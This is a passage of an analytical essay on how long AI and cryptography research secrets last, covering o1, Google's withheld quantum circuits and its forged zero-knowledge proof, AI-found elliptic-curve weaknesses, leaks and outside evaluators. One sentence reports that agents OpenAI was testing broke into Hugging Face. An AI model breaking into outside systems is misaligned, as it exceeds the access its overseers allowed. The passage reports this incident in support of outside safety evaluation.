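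The timing fits this. No rival released anything comparable during the ten months in which OpenAI kept o1 to itself, and five did in the 24 weeks after the announcement. Some of the delay would have happened anyway. DeepSeek finished V3 only in December 2024, so it could not have built R1 on that model much sooner, whatever OpenAI had told it. Google and Anthropic already had strong models in early 2024, so OpenAI's silence may have delayed them by most of the ten months. That would make it the most effective secrecy among the AI cases, though nobody outside those companies knows how far along they were.

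Releasing o1 without explanation would probably have protected OpenAI's idea for only a few more weeks. Users could see that the model paused before answering, and they paid for text that they weren't allowed to read. Any competent rival would have concluded that it was writing out a chain of thought, and the July leak had already pointed to STaR. OpenAI's explanation may have spared rivals some doubt about whether the method relied on training or on search at the time of use. To protect the idea for much longer, OpenAI would have had to withhold the product too.

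### Google's circuits and the proof that they exist

Google's case is clearer because Google released no product that anyone could reverse-engineer. It concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret number $k$ and publishes the point that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself $k$ times. Computing that point is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work backwards to $k$ in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do so with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but how large it would need to be is an open question.

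*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimated that breaking the elliptic curve Bitcoin uses would take a much smaller quantum computation than earlier researchers had estimated. It would need either 1,200 logical qubits (quantum bits protected against errors) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that mostly determine the running time, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could then find a key in about nine minutes, roughly the time Bitcoin takes to record a transaction.

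The reduction came from a better circuit for adding two points, the step that the attack repeats most. Google had published such circuits before, including its most efficient ones for breaking RSA. This time it published the computing resources the attack would need but kept the circuits secret. Babbush and colleagues argued that defenders need to know how soon an attack could be possible, or they will put off an expensive switch to new cryptography, but that only attackers need the circuits. An embargo of a few months is usually long enough to fix a software flaw, but replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes years. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company had consulted the US government.

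People could easily have dismissed a resource estimate published without evidence, and even a baseless one could have frightened cryptocurrency owners into selling. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people verify that a claim is true without learning why.

Suppose Ben is colour-blind and Anna wants to convince him that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, though he still can't tell which ball is which colour.

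Google's proof can be checked without exchanging messages with Google. Its researchers wrote a program that takes a circuit and checks whether it adds points correctly on 9,000 random inputs. They ran it on their secret circuit and published a short cryptographic certificate that the check had succeeded. The certificate is tied to a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so Google can't substitute another one. The program also derives the test inputs from the circuit, which stops Google from choosing easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on one input in a hundred would pass all 9,000 tests with probability $0.99^{9000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-40}$. Google's circuit could still be wrong on a very small share of inputs, but Shor's algorithm tolerates such errors.

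Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed that they ran an ordinary reversible circuit on a quantum computer and used a known shortcut called windowed arithmetic. Neither fact would surprise a specialist. The exact size of the circuit probably helped outsiders more, because it gave them a target.

### Who reconstructed the circuits

In April, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to publish a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the bugs let the company's researchers certify an impossible circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program, and its estimates still stood, but outsiders had been trusting faulty code in place of the circuits.

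At the start of June, Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which describes circuits about as good as Google's. They need about 1.5 percent more qubits and between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days between Google's paper and Schrottenloher's.

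Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google about a year earlier, was not surprised. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team did not expect the secret to last the year. Months before, Google had published a paper on a quantum algorithm for a different purpose, which included a new way to multiply numbers using little space. Multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources when adding points on a curve. Anyone who read the earlier paper with the new claim in mind could, in Gidney's words, "put two and two together", and Schrottenloher did.

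The trick concerns division, which point addition requires. In this kind of arithmetic, computers divide with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a long series of small steps that each depend on a comparison. Schrottenloher's circuit runs the steps once and records the outcome of each comparison in a compressed list. It then replays the list on another number, which turns that number directly into the result. This saves qubits and gates because the circuit doesn't have to compute and store an inverse separately.

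*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which more than a hundred participants and their AI agents improved a circuit for the same task. Anyone could submit a change, a program checked it, and everyone else could build on it. A circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better. By 26 July the best score was 86 percent below the starting circuit's and less than half of Google's.

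| Circuit for adding two points | Published | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March 2026 (size only) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | March 2026 (size only) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June 2026 | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June 2026 | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score | July 2026 | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
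| ECDSA.Fail, adapted to the full attack | 2026 | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The best-scoring circuit had a slightly easier task than Google's, because the competition supplied one of the two points in ordinary form. The adapted version in the last row performs the harder task, and its score is still about a third lower than Google's. Long and colleagues don't claim a strict improvement, because the teams count resources differently.

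### Did the secrecy backfire?

In *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Bischoff objects that withholding methods hinders science in general, because other researchers can't build on what they haven't seen. Bischoff also points to the flawed proof and to the failure of the secrecy, writing that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Gidney's account differs. He congratulates Schrottenloher on being the first to match the circuits, two months after Google's paper. In the first weeks, the proof was forged, but the circuits had not been matched.

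Gidney also concluded that Google should have published the method. He gives three reasons for expecting such secrets to fail. First, refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists can remove most of the difficulty of finding it. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Third, criminals and governments can learn from a zero-knowledge proof exactly whom to threaten for the answer.

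It's hard to say how much the secrecy itself contributed. An openly published circuit would have attracted people too, and they could have started improving it at once instead of first reconstructing it. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the Google paper and the paper on the competition, so there was some overlap between the people behind the Google paper and those who wanted better public estimates. Google plainly failed to keep others from having such circuits.

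Even a perfectly kept secret would not have delayed any attack yet. According to Bischoff, the largest quantum computers in July 2026 had just under 100 logical qubits, and the attack needs about twelve times as many. Gidney puts the chance of a large enough machine within a few years at more than 10 percent but not more than 50. In the earlier delay formula, $R$ is years away and the secret lasted only two months, so the delay is zero. Google's best argument was that a more efficient circuit brings $R$ closer, because it can run on a smaller machine. Withholding the circuit could have prevented that only if it had stayed secret until somebody built such a machine.

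The case is weaker evidence about secrets in general because the key technique was already in print. A discovery that relied on an unpublished trick might well have stayed secret longer, as differential cryptanalysis did. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Drake advising readers to assume from now on that researchers will hold back their best algorithms, and to treat a sudden lack of publications as a "tell-tale sign". Flerov guessed from such a lack in 1942 that there was an American bomb project.

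### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

But anyone who learns an attack that runs on ordinary computers can use it straight away. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 may allow such attacks. The companies said that the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, and that researchers found them while testing unreleased models. Neither company named an algorithm or disclosed its methods or the exact dates of discovery.

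Anthropic and OpenAI had a defensive reason for announcing the result. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and that even quantum computers are not expected to break. Every organisation has to make its own switch, and few hurry without a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

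A rough calculation shows why they might be in a hurry. Suppose outsiders would find the weaknesses at an average rate of once a year. The chance that the secret lasts until the end of June 2027 is then $e^{-0.57}$, or 57 percent. According to Long and colleagues, a draft timetable from the US standards agency NIST would forbid some older algorithms only after 2035. The chance that the secret lasts that long is about one in 9,000. The rate is invented, but any plausible rate supports using the months gained by secrecy to replace the cryptography.

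Advice to defenders can also show attackers where to look. On 2 December, three days before the companies spoke up, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to switch immediately or, where they couldn't, to use the strongest options on a list from 2015. On 4 December Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, noted that this list allows elliptic curves only in a larger size, with 384-bit numbers, and that Google's browser Chrome was dropping certificates that use a common 256-bit curve. Wang concluded that the weakness affects elliptic curves of the smaller size. On 7 December the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the flaw was in elliptic curve cryptography, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). If the report is right, a blogger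 using public documents identified the target before the companies had confirmed the discovery.

Wang went further and speculated that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015, when it unexpectedly told suppliers not to bother moving to elliptic curves. If so, the agency kept a mathematical secret for eleven years until AI found it again. The NSA cited progress in quantum computing at the time, which Wang finds unconvincing because no machine then came close. The evidence is circumstantial, and a British official has contradicted Wang's theory. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NSA had briefed his agency, but if it had known of the weakness for years, it might not have told its allies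 that.

Officials also disagreed, at least in tone, about the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day it and two other agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if an attack is possible but still very expensive. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how much an attack would cost.

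### Were there two discoveries or one?

The companies said that their researchers had found weaknesses separately. If so, this is the most striking evidence so far of how fast AI can rediscover an idea. But the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic found the flaw in October and OpenAI "largely reproduced" it in November. The word "reproduced" suggests that OpenAI may already have known that Anthropic had found it.

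The joint statement is compatible with three explanations. OpenAI's researchers may have heard nothing about Anthropic's result, in which case two laboratories independently found the same weakness within about a month. They may have heard that Anthropic had broken something involving elliptic curves, in which case the second discovery, much like Schrottenloher's circuits, is evidence about the effect of hints rather than about independent rediscovery. Or the two companies may have found different weaknesses in the same kind of cryptography.

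Even two fully independent discoveries would reveal little about the rate of discovery. If discoveries arrive at random and one gap between them is a month, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gap runs from about eight days to more than three years. The two laboratories were also not typical outsiders, because they had similarly capable models at the same time and were both testing them on cryptography. A group without such a model might have taken much longer, so the rate for everyone else probably depends on when they get one.

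The companies named no algorithm, so nobody outside can tell whether the weakness rests on a single idea. It might be one observation that a good mathematician could exploit after hearing a sentence, in which case the published clues may be nearly enough for a strong team to find it. But it might also be a long construction with hundreds of steps, and then knowing the target would save the team little of the work.

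### AI as a rediscoverer

Gidney's and Google's secrets were always at risk from a clever person who learned that something could be done and tried to do it. AI agents reduce the effort of trying and can make many attempts at once. In the ECDSA.Fail competition, the organisers had accepted more than 400 improvements by late July, from participants who mostly used general-purpose coding agents. Long and colleagues judge that the agents complemented human judgement rather than replacing it, since people still chose directions and noticed when a line of work had stopped producing results.

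The competition suited agents because a program could check every attempt. Google's zero-knowledge proof had unintentionally given them the same advantage. To make the proof verifiable, Google had to publish exactly what its circuit did, how large it was, and the code that tests a circuit, which is nearly everything required for an automated search. A laboratory that announces a secret result this way convinces the public, but it also gives every rival with an AI agent a target and a way to check whether they have reached it.

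A vaguer announcement reveals less. Anthropic and OpenAI published no numbers and nothing to test against, but an agent looking for a weakness in a cipher can still check its work by trying the attack on a small version of the cipher. Wang expects a Chinese model to find the December weaknesses within months to a year, and believes that there are no mathematical secrets any more. That is a bold extrapolation, but the two companies evidently worry about something similar. They said they were tightening the safeguards on their models, including those used only in-house, so that the models would not help anyone break widely used encryption. If these safeguards work, they will slow rediscovery by everyone who depends on those models, but not by people using models whose weights anyone can download.

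Ideas about training AI are harder for agents to rediscover than ideas in mathematics, because testing one can require an expensive training run. But some can be tested on a small scale. TinyZero cost $30 a run, so the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent turning V3-Base into R1 would pay for nearly 10,000 such experiments, more than any human team would want to supervise. Such a search could find ideas that work in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it would have missed reasoning training if the agents had used the model with 0.5 billion, which only learned to guess. If an idea works only in the largest models, agents can't rediscover it without the money to train one.

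## If only a few can afford to use an idea, is it still worth guarding?

An idea is worth keeping secret only from rivals who can afford to use it. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help protect AI companies from espionage by such rivals. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they "may be succeeding", but he gave no example.

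A few lines of code can be worth millions of dollars because the saving grows with the size of the training run. An idea that halves the compute saves a large company $100 million on a $200 million run, but saves a student only $5,000 on a $10,000 run, even though both could understand it in a minute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a start-up with far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, describes training a model for about $4 million that would otherwise have cost more than $100 million. Magic had been improving its methods for some time, though, so the saving probably came from many ideas.

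### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Amodei's account of costs also gives a reason not to worry much about such secrets. He said that better methods cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year, while spending on the best models grew about tenfold. Whoever has more chips can train a better model, however cheap training becomes. A laboratory with the most chips could therefore publish its ideas and stay ahead, and a government that wanted to hold a rival back could restrict chips, which are much easier to intercept than ideas.

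But restricting chips makes ideas that save compute more valuable to the rival. In an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei estimated, based on outside reports, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips. A company with that many chips that can't buy more would gain as much from an idea that halves the compute it needs as from another 50,000 chips. An American laboratory that published such an idea would undo part of what the export controls had achieved.

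Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who gains when training gets cheaper. In their model, an investment of $i$ dollars buys an amount of compute $f_h(i)$, which depends on hardware prices. The compute then yields a performance of

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where $f_a$ depends on the training methods. When methods improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

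Suppose three developers have $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million to spend, and a model with some dangerous ability costs $150 million to train. Then somebody finds an idea that halves the compute needed for training. The table shows how much each developer would have had to spend without the idea to get the same result.

| Budget | Worth with the idea | Can train the dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
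| $1 billion | $2 billion | With or without the idea |
| $100 million | $200 million | Only with the idea |
| $10 million | $20 million | No |

If all three developers learn the idea, the richest still has ten times the effective budget of the second and will probably reach the next ability first. But two developers, rather than one, can then train the dangerous model. If only the richest knows the idea, its effective budget grows from ten times the second's to twenty.

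Whether the idea is worth guarding therefore depends on what one fears. The leader's advantage does little to reassure someone worried about misuse once a second developer can train the dangerous model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them, but they doubt this would work as well in biotechnology. Someone who mainly wants the leader to stay ahead has less reason to worry about publication, because it leaves the ratio between the budgets unchanged.

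In the earlier delay formula, an idea like this changes $R$, the date by which a rival can afford to act. If other methods keep getting four times cheaper each year, a rival with a fixed budget that is short by a factor of two catches up in $\log_4 2 = 0.5$ years, so secrecy delays it by six months at most. If its budget also grows tenfold each year, the delay is about ten weeks.

Catching up may be even faster than Amodei thought. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least compute. It finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, counting improvements made after the initial training. At those rates, a secret that halves the compute needed gives its holder a lead of two to three months.

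These estimates take the rest of the field's progress as given, but that progress depends partly on published and leaked ideas. If every leading laboratory guarded its ideas well, everyone else would improve more slowly and each secret would give a longer lead. Secrets also add up, so five independent ideas that each halve the compute would give a lead of two and a half years at Amodei's rate. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he thought two years was the largest lead over China the United States could hope for, and that the country might use six months of that lead to make its models safe.

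### Gains that grow with scale

Many ideas save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, rather than halving it for everyone as in the example above. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so although the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, the improvements together cut compute by a factor of only 7.9.

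Most of the missing gain seems to have come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate a factor of about 77 at the scale of the leading models of 2017. The other was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

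Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule 3.7, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. But the transformer's advantage grew even within the range they tested.

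If the most valuable ideas work this way, a thief with little compute gets only a small part of the benefit, so lack of compute protects these ideas better than my simple example suggests. It offers much less protection between companies of similar size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that triples its training compute in a year. The year's new methods are about three times as efficient as the old ones at the new scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. A rival with a third of the company's compute would therefore get most of the benefit from stealing them.

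Much of the gain comes from better data rather than short ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs and settings had made it 3.7 times more efficient. A good rule for filtering text may fit in a sentence, but the collection is far too big to memorize, and a rival who learns only the rule still has to gather and filter the text.

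### Does finding such an idea take large experiments?

A laboratory is unlikely to discover an idea whose benefit doesn't show up in any experiment it can afford. The clearest example is the Chinchilla rule, which, according to Gundlach and colleagues, was hardly better than OpenAI's earlier advice at the scales OpenAI had tested. The two diverged only in larger runs. Later researchers traced OpenAI's mistake partly to the small size of its test models. A university that could afford only small runs could have repeated them for years without noticing the mistake. The transformer, by contrast, beat the LSTM about eightfold even in tiny models.

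Researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas don't work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}.$$

A rival with the same staff and a tenth of the compute for experiments would progress at $0.1^{0.45}$, or about 35 percent, of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need six to seven times as many researchers. The exponents are assumptions, and a formula for average progress can't predict when somebody will think of a particular idea. But the model suggests that a stolen idea may be worth more than the compute it saves in training, because the thief also avoids running all the experiments that failed before somebody found it.

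However, a shortage of chips gives people a strong reason to look for ways to save compute. The research group Epoch AI describes three techniques that helped DeepSeek train its V3 model with a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3. One reduces how much the model stores about the text it has already processed. Another improves on "mixture of experts", a design in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each word. The third trains the model to predict several words at once. DeepSeek developed these techniques without the largest stock of chips and then published them. So the rivals who would gain most from an American laboratory's compute-saving ideas may also be the most likely to find their own.

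### How a few lines get out

The best-documented way for ideas to move between labs is through people changing jobs. Geoffrey Irving took his experience with scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI knowing about scaling and RLHF. In June 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Trapit Bansal, one of the main contributors to o1. Mark Chen told OpenAI's staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Nobody has shown that the recruits passed on secrets, but they could hardly forget which approaches had worked, and hiring them was legal.

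Employers can do little about this in California, where courts generally don't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. DeepMind has used such agreements in Britain, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some lasted a year. If an idea that halves the compute is worth six months at most, one employee's knowledge of it would be nearly worthless by the end of a year-long agreement.

Secrets also spread in conversation. Buck reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, though he doesn't say how they found out. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in March 2023. By July, a podcast guest and the research firm SemiAnalysis had publicly described it as a mixture of experts, and SemiAnalysis put its size at about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and the source isn't publicly known. Google researchers had published the modern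 version of mixture of experts in 2017, so the valuable news was that the best model at the time apparently used it.

Spies and hackers have taken material from AI companies too. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but someone might explain a new idea in a sentence on a forum. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese companies.

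Ding's case shows that such theft happens, but it involved the kind of theft that is easiest to catch, because copying a thousand files leaves records that remembering a sentence does not. I know of no public case in which a spy stole a single-idea AI insight and a rival then used it, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A short idea would also be more convenient for the thief than a finished model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one is much harder because its makers designed it for their own machines.

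Outsiders can also study the product. In March 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities copied the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only ordinary paid access. They also worked out the internal width of a larger model. They learned about the models' design this way, but hardly anything about how OpenAI had trained them. Customers could see o1 pausing to think, but they can't tell from using two equally good models that one cost half as much to train. They may guess from a low price that a company has found a saving, but not what it is. Ideas that only save compute are therefore among the easier ones to hide while selling the product.

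### What compartmentalisation can stop

Compartmentalisation means telling people only the secrets they need for their own work. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic tries to limit how many people know each of its "compute multipliers", methods that save as much computing power as extra chips would provide. The earlier model of leaks shows why this helps. In its example, sharing a secret with 100 people who might each leak it cuts its average life from five years to ten months. With ten people, the average is three years and four months. Cutting the number to one adds only another 17 months, because by then rediscovery is the main danger.

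OpenAI tried to keep the method behind o1 secret. According to a 2025 *Financial Times* report, employees working on the project, then called Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Part of the idea still reached Reuters two months before the release, but the rest of the method stayed out of the press, and no rival released a comparable model in that time. The restriction may have helped, although outsiders don't know what rival laboratories had heard.

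Dividing up knowledge protects a long secret better than a short one. A company can give each engineer one part of a 40,000-line pipeline, and an engineer who leaves takes knowledge of only that part. It can't usefully split an idea that fits in a few lines of code, because anyone who needs to run or repair those lines can read them and probably understand them. But it can share different ideas with different people, so that a rival who hires one of them learns one compute multiplier and not all of them.

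Compartments also don't stop spies who have authorized access. The Manhattan Project kept most of its workers ignorant of what they were building, but at Los Alamos Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists be able to discuss the whole problem. Two of the scientists with that access, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spies. And no internal rule can stop an outsider from having the same idea.

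### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI revealed how much it had improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it further. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the record because he wanted companies to agree on shared safety limits based on such measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

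The measure is log-perplexity, also called the loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next in a text, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the actual next word or fragment.

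OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by 0.156 a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden change might come from the way OpenAI measured the models. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that the sample was small, and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into fragments, which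 could distort comparisons with the oldest models.

Competitors now know that pretraining had a lot of room for improvement and roughly when OpenAI started to exploit it. They can't tell from the curve whether OpenAI had a new idea, because a much bigger model, better methods, better data or some mixture of these could have produced it. By the formula OpenAI published in 2020, a model would need about eleven times as many parameters to lower its loss from 0.91 to 0.76 if nothing else changed. That number is only a rough guide, because OpenAI measured a different kind of text this time.

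Some of the explanation may already be public. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, infers it from outside reports and a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used compute it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but thinks any alternative should have to explain the evidence better. If gw is right, a rival may not be able to copy the leap with a few lines of code.

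Anthropic responded 12 days after OpenAI's post, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling laws paper, published the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that "labs rarely share this kind of data" and warns that it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning. Raschka would also like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the compute used for each model. If recent models had a much lower loss than older methods would have achieved with the same compute, competitors would know that OpenAI had found better methods or data, and roughly how much they were worth. They still wouldn't know what OpenAI had changed, but they would have a good reason to spend money finding out.

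## What does keeping ideas secret cost?

OpenAI hopes companies will agree on shared safety limits, but they can hardly do so while each keeps its figures to itself. Secrecy about ideas causes a similar problem, because hiding an idea from rivals also hides it from people who would have found its flaws or prepared for its effects. Keeping an AI idea secret has probably seldom delayed rivals by more than a year, so even modest harms could outweigh the benefit.

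### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Outsiders could improve and criticise RLHF because its inventors had published it. In 2023, a Stanford group turned the published formula into a simpler training method. The same year, Casper, Davies and colleagues, many of them at universities, wrote a long survey of RLHF's flaws.

Reasoning training was harder to study at first, because OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought. In January 2025 James Chua and Owain Evans tested whether the written reasoning of reasoning models reveals what influences their answers. They added misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when a model followed it. They could do this with models based on Gemini and Qwen, but not with o1, then the leading reasoning model. They also couldn't tell what in the models' training caused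 their results, because the developers had published too little about it.

Companies may also be withholding safety findings. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suspects that they have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science, meaning research on making AI do what its developers intend, that they can't publish because it is too closely tied to their training secrets. Tan's only evidence is that an Anthropic post about how it shapes its models' motivations gave few details, and Anthropic may have had little more to say. But the suspicion is plausible because developers often use the same methods to make a model safe and to make it useful. RLHF, for example, began as safety research, and a company that invented it today might well keep it secret.

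Defenders of secrecy can reply that a company can have a method checked without publishing it, by inviting outsiders in under a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the company, because testing a finished model misses failures that happen earlier. Its example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or refute. The public could then learn whether a claim holds without learning the method behind it.

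In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised something similar. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

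The companies disputed parts of this account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

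OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, but it may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo can at least show readers where the gaps are, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence,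 and nobody will know how much is missing until the reports come out.

### Politics inside secret projects

A secretive organisation may also make worse decisions. Kantrowitz (1989), a Dartmouth professor who had chaired a large research laboratory, argued this about military technology in peacetime. He distinguished ordinary errors from "cherished" ones, which powerful people don't want corrected because they have staked money or their reputation on them. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project they have to persuade the same people whom the correction would embarrass, so the side with more political strength wins. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because inventors usually need to win support outside the hierarchy first. Kantrowitz thought these problems mattered less for small, predictable improvements than for large advances,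 which involve more mistakes.

Kantrowitz also thought secrecy encourages corruption. In 1982 President Reagan issued an order forbidding officials to classify information in order to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes. Kantrowitz took this list to show what people use secrecy for.

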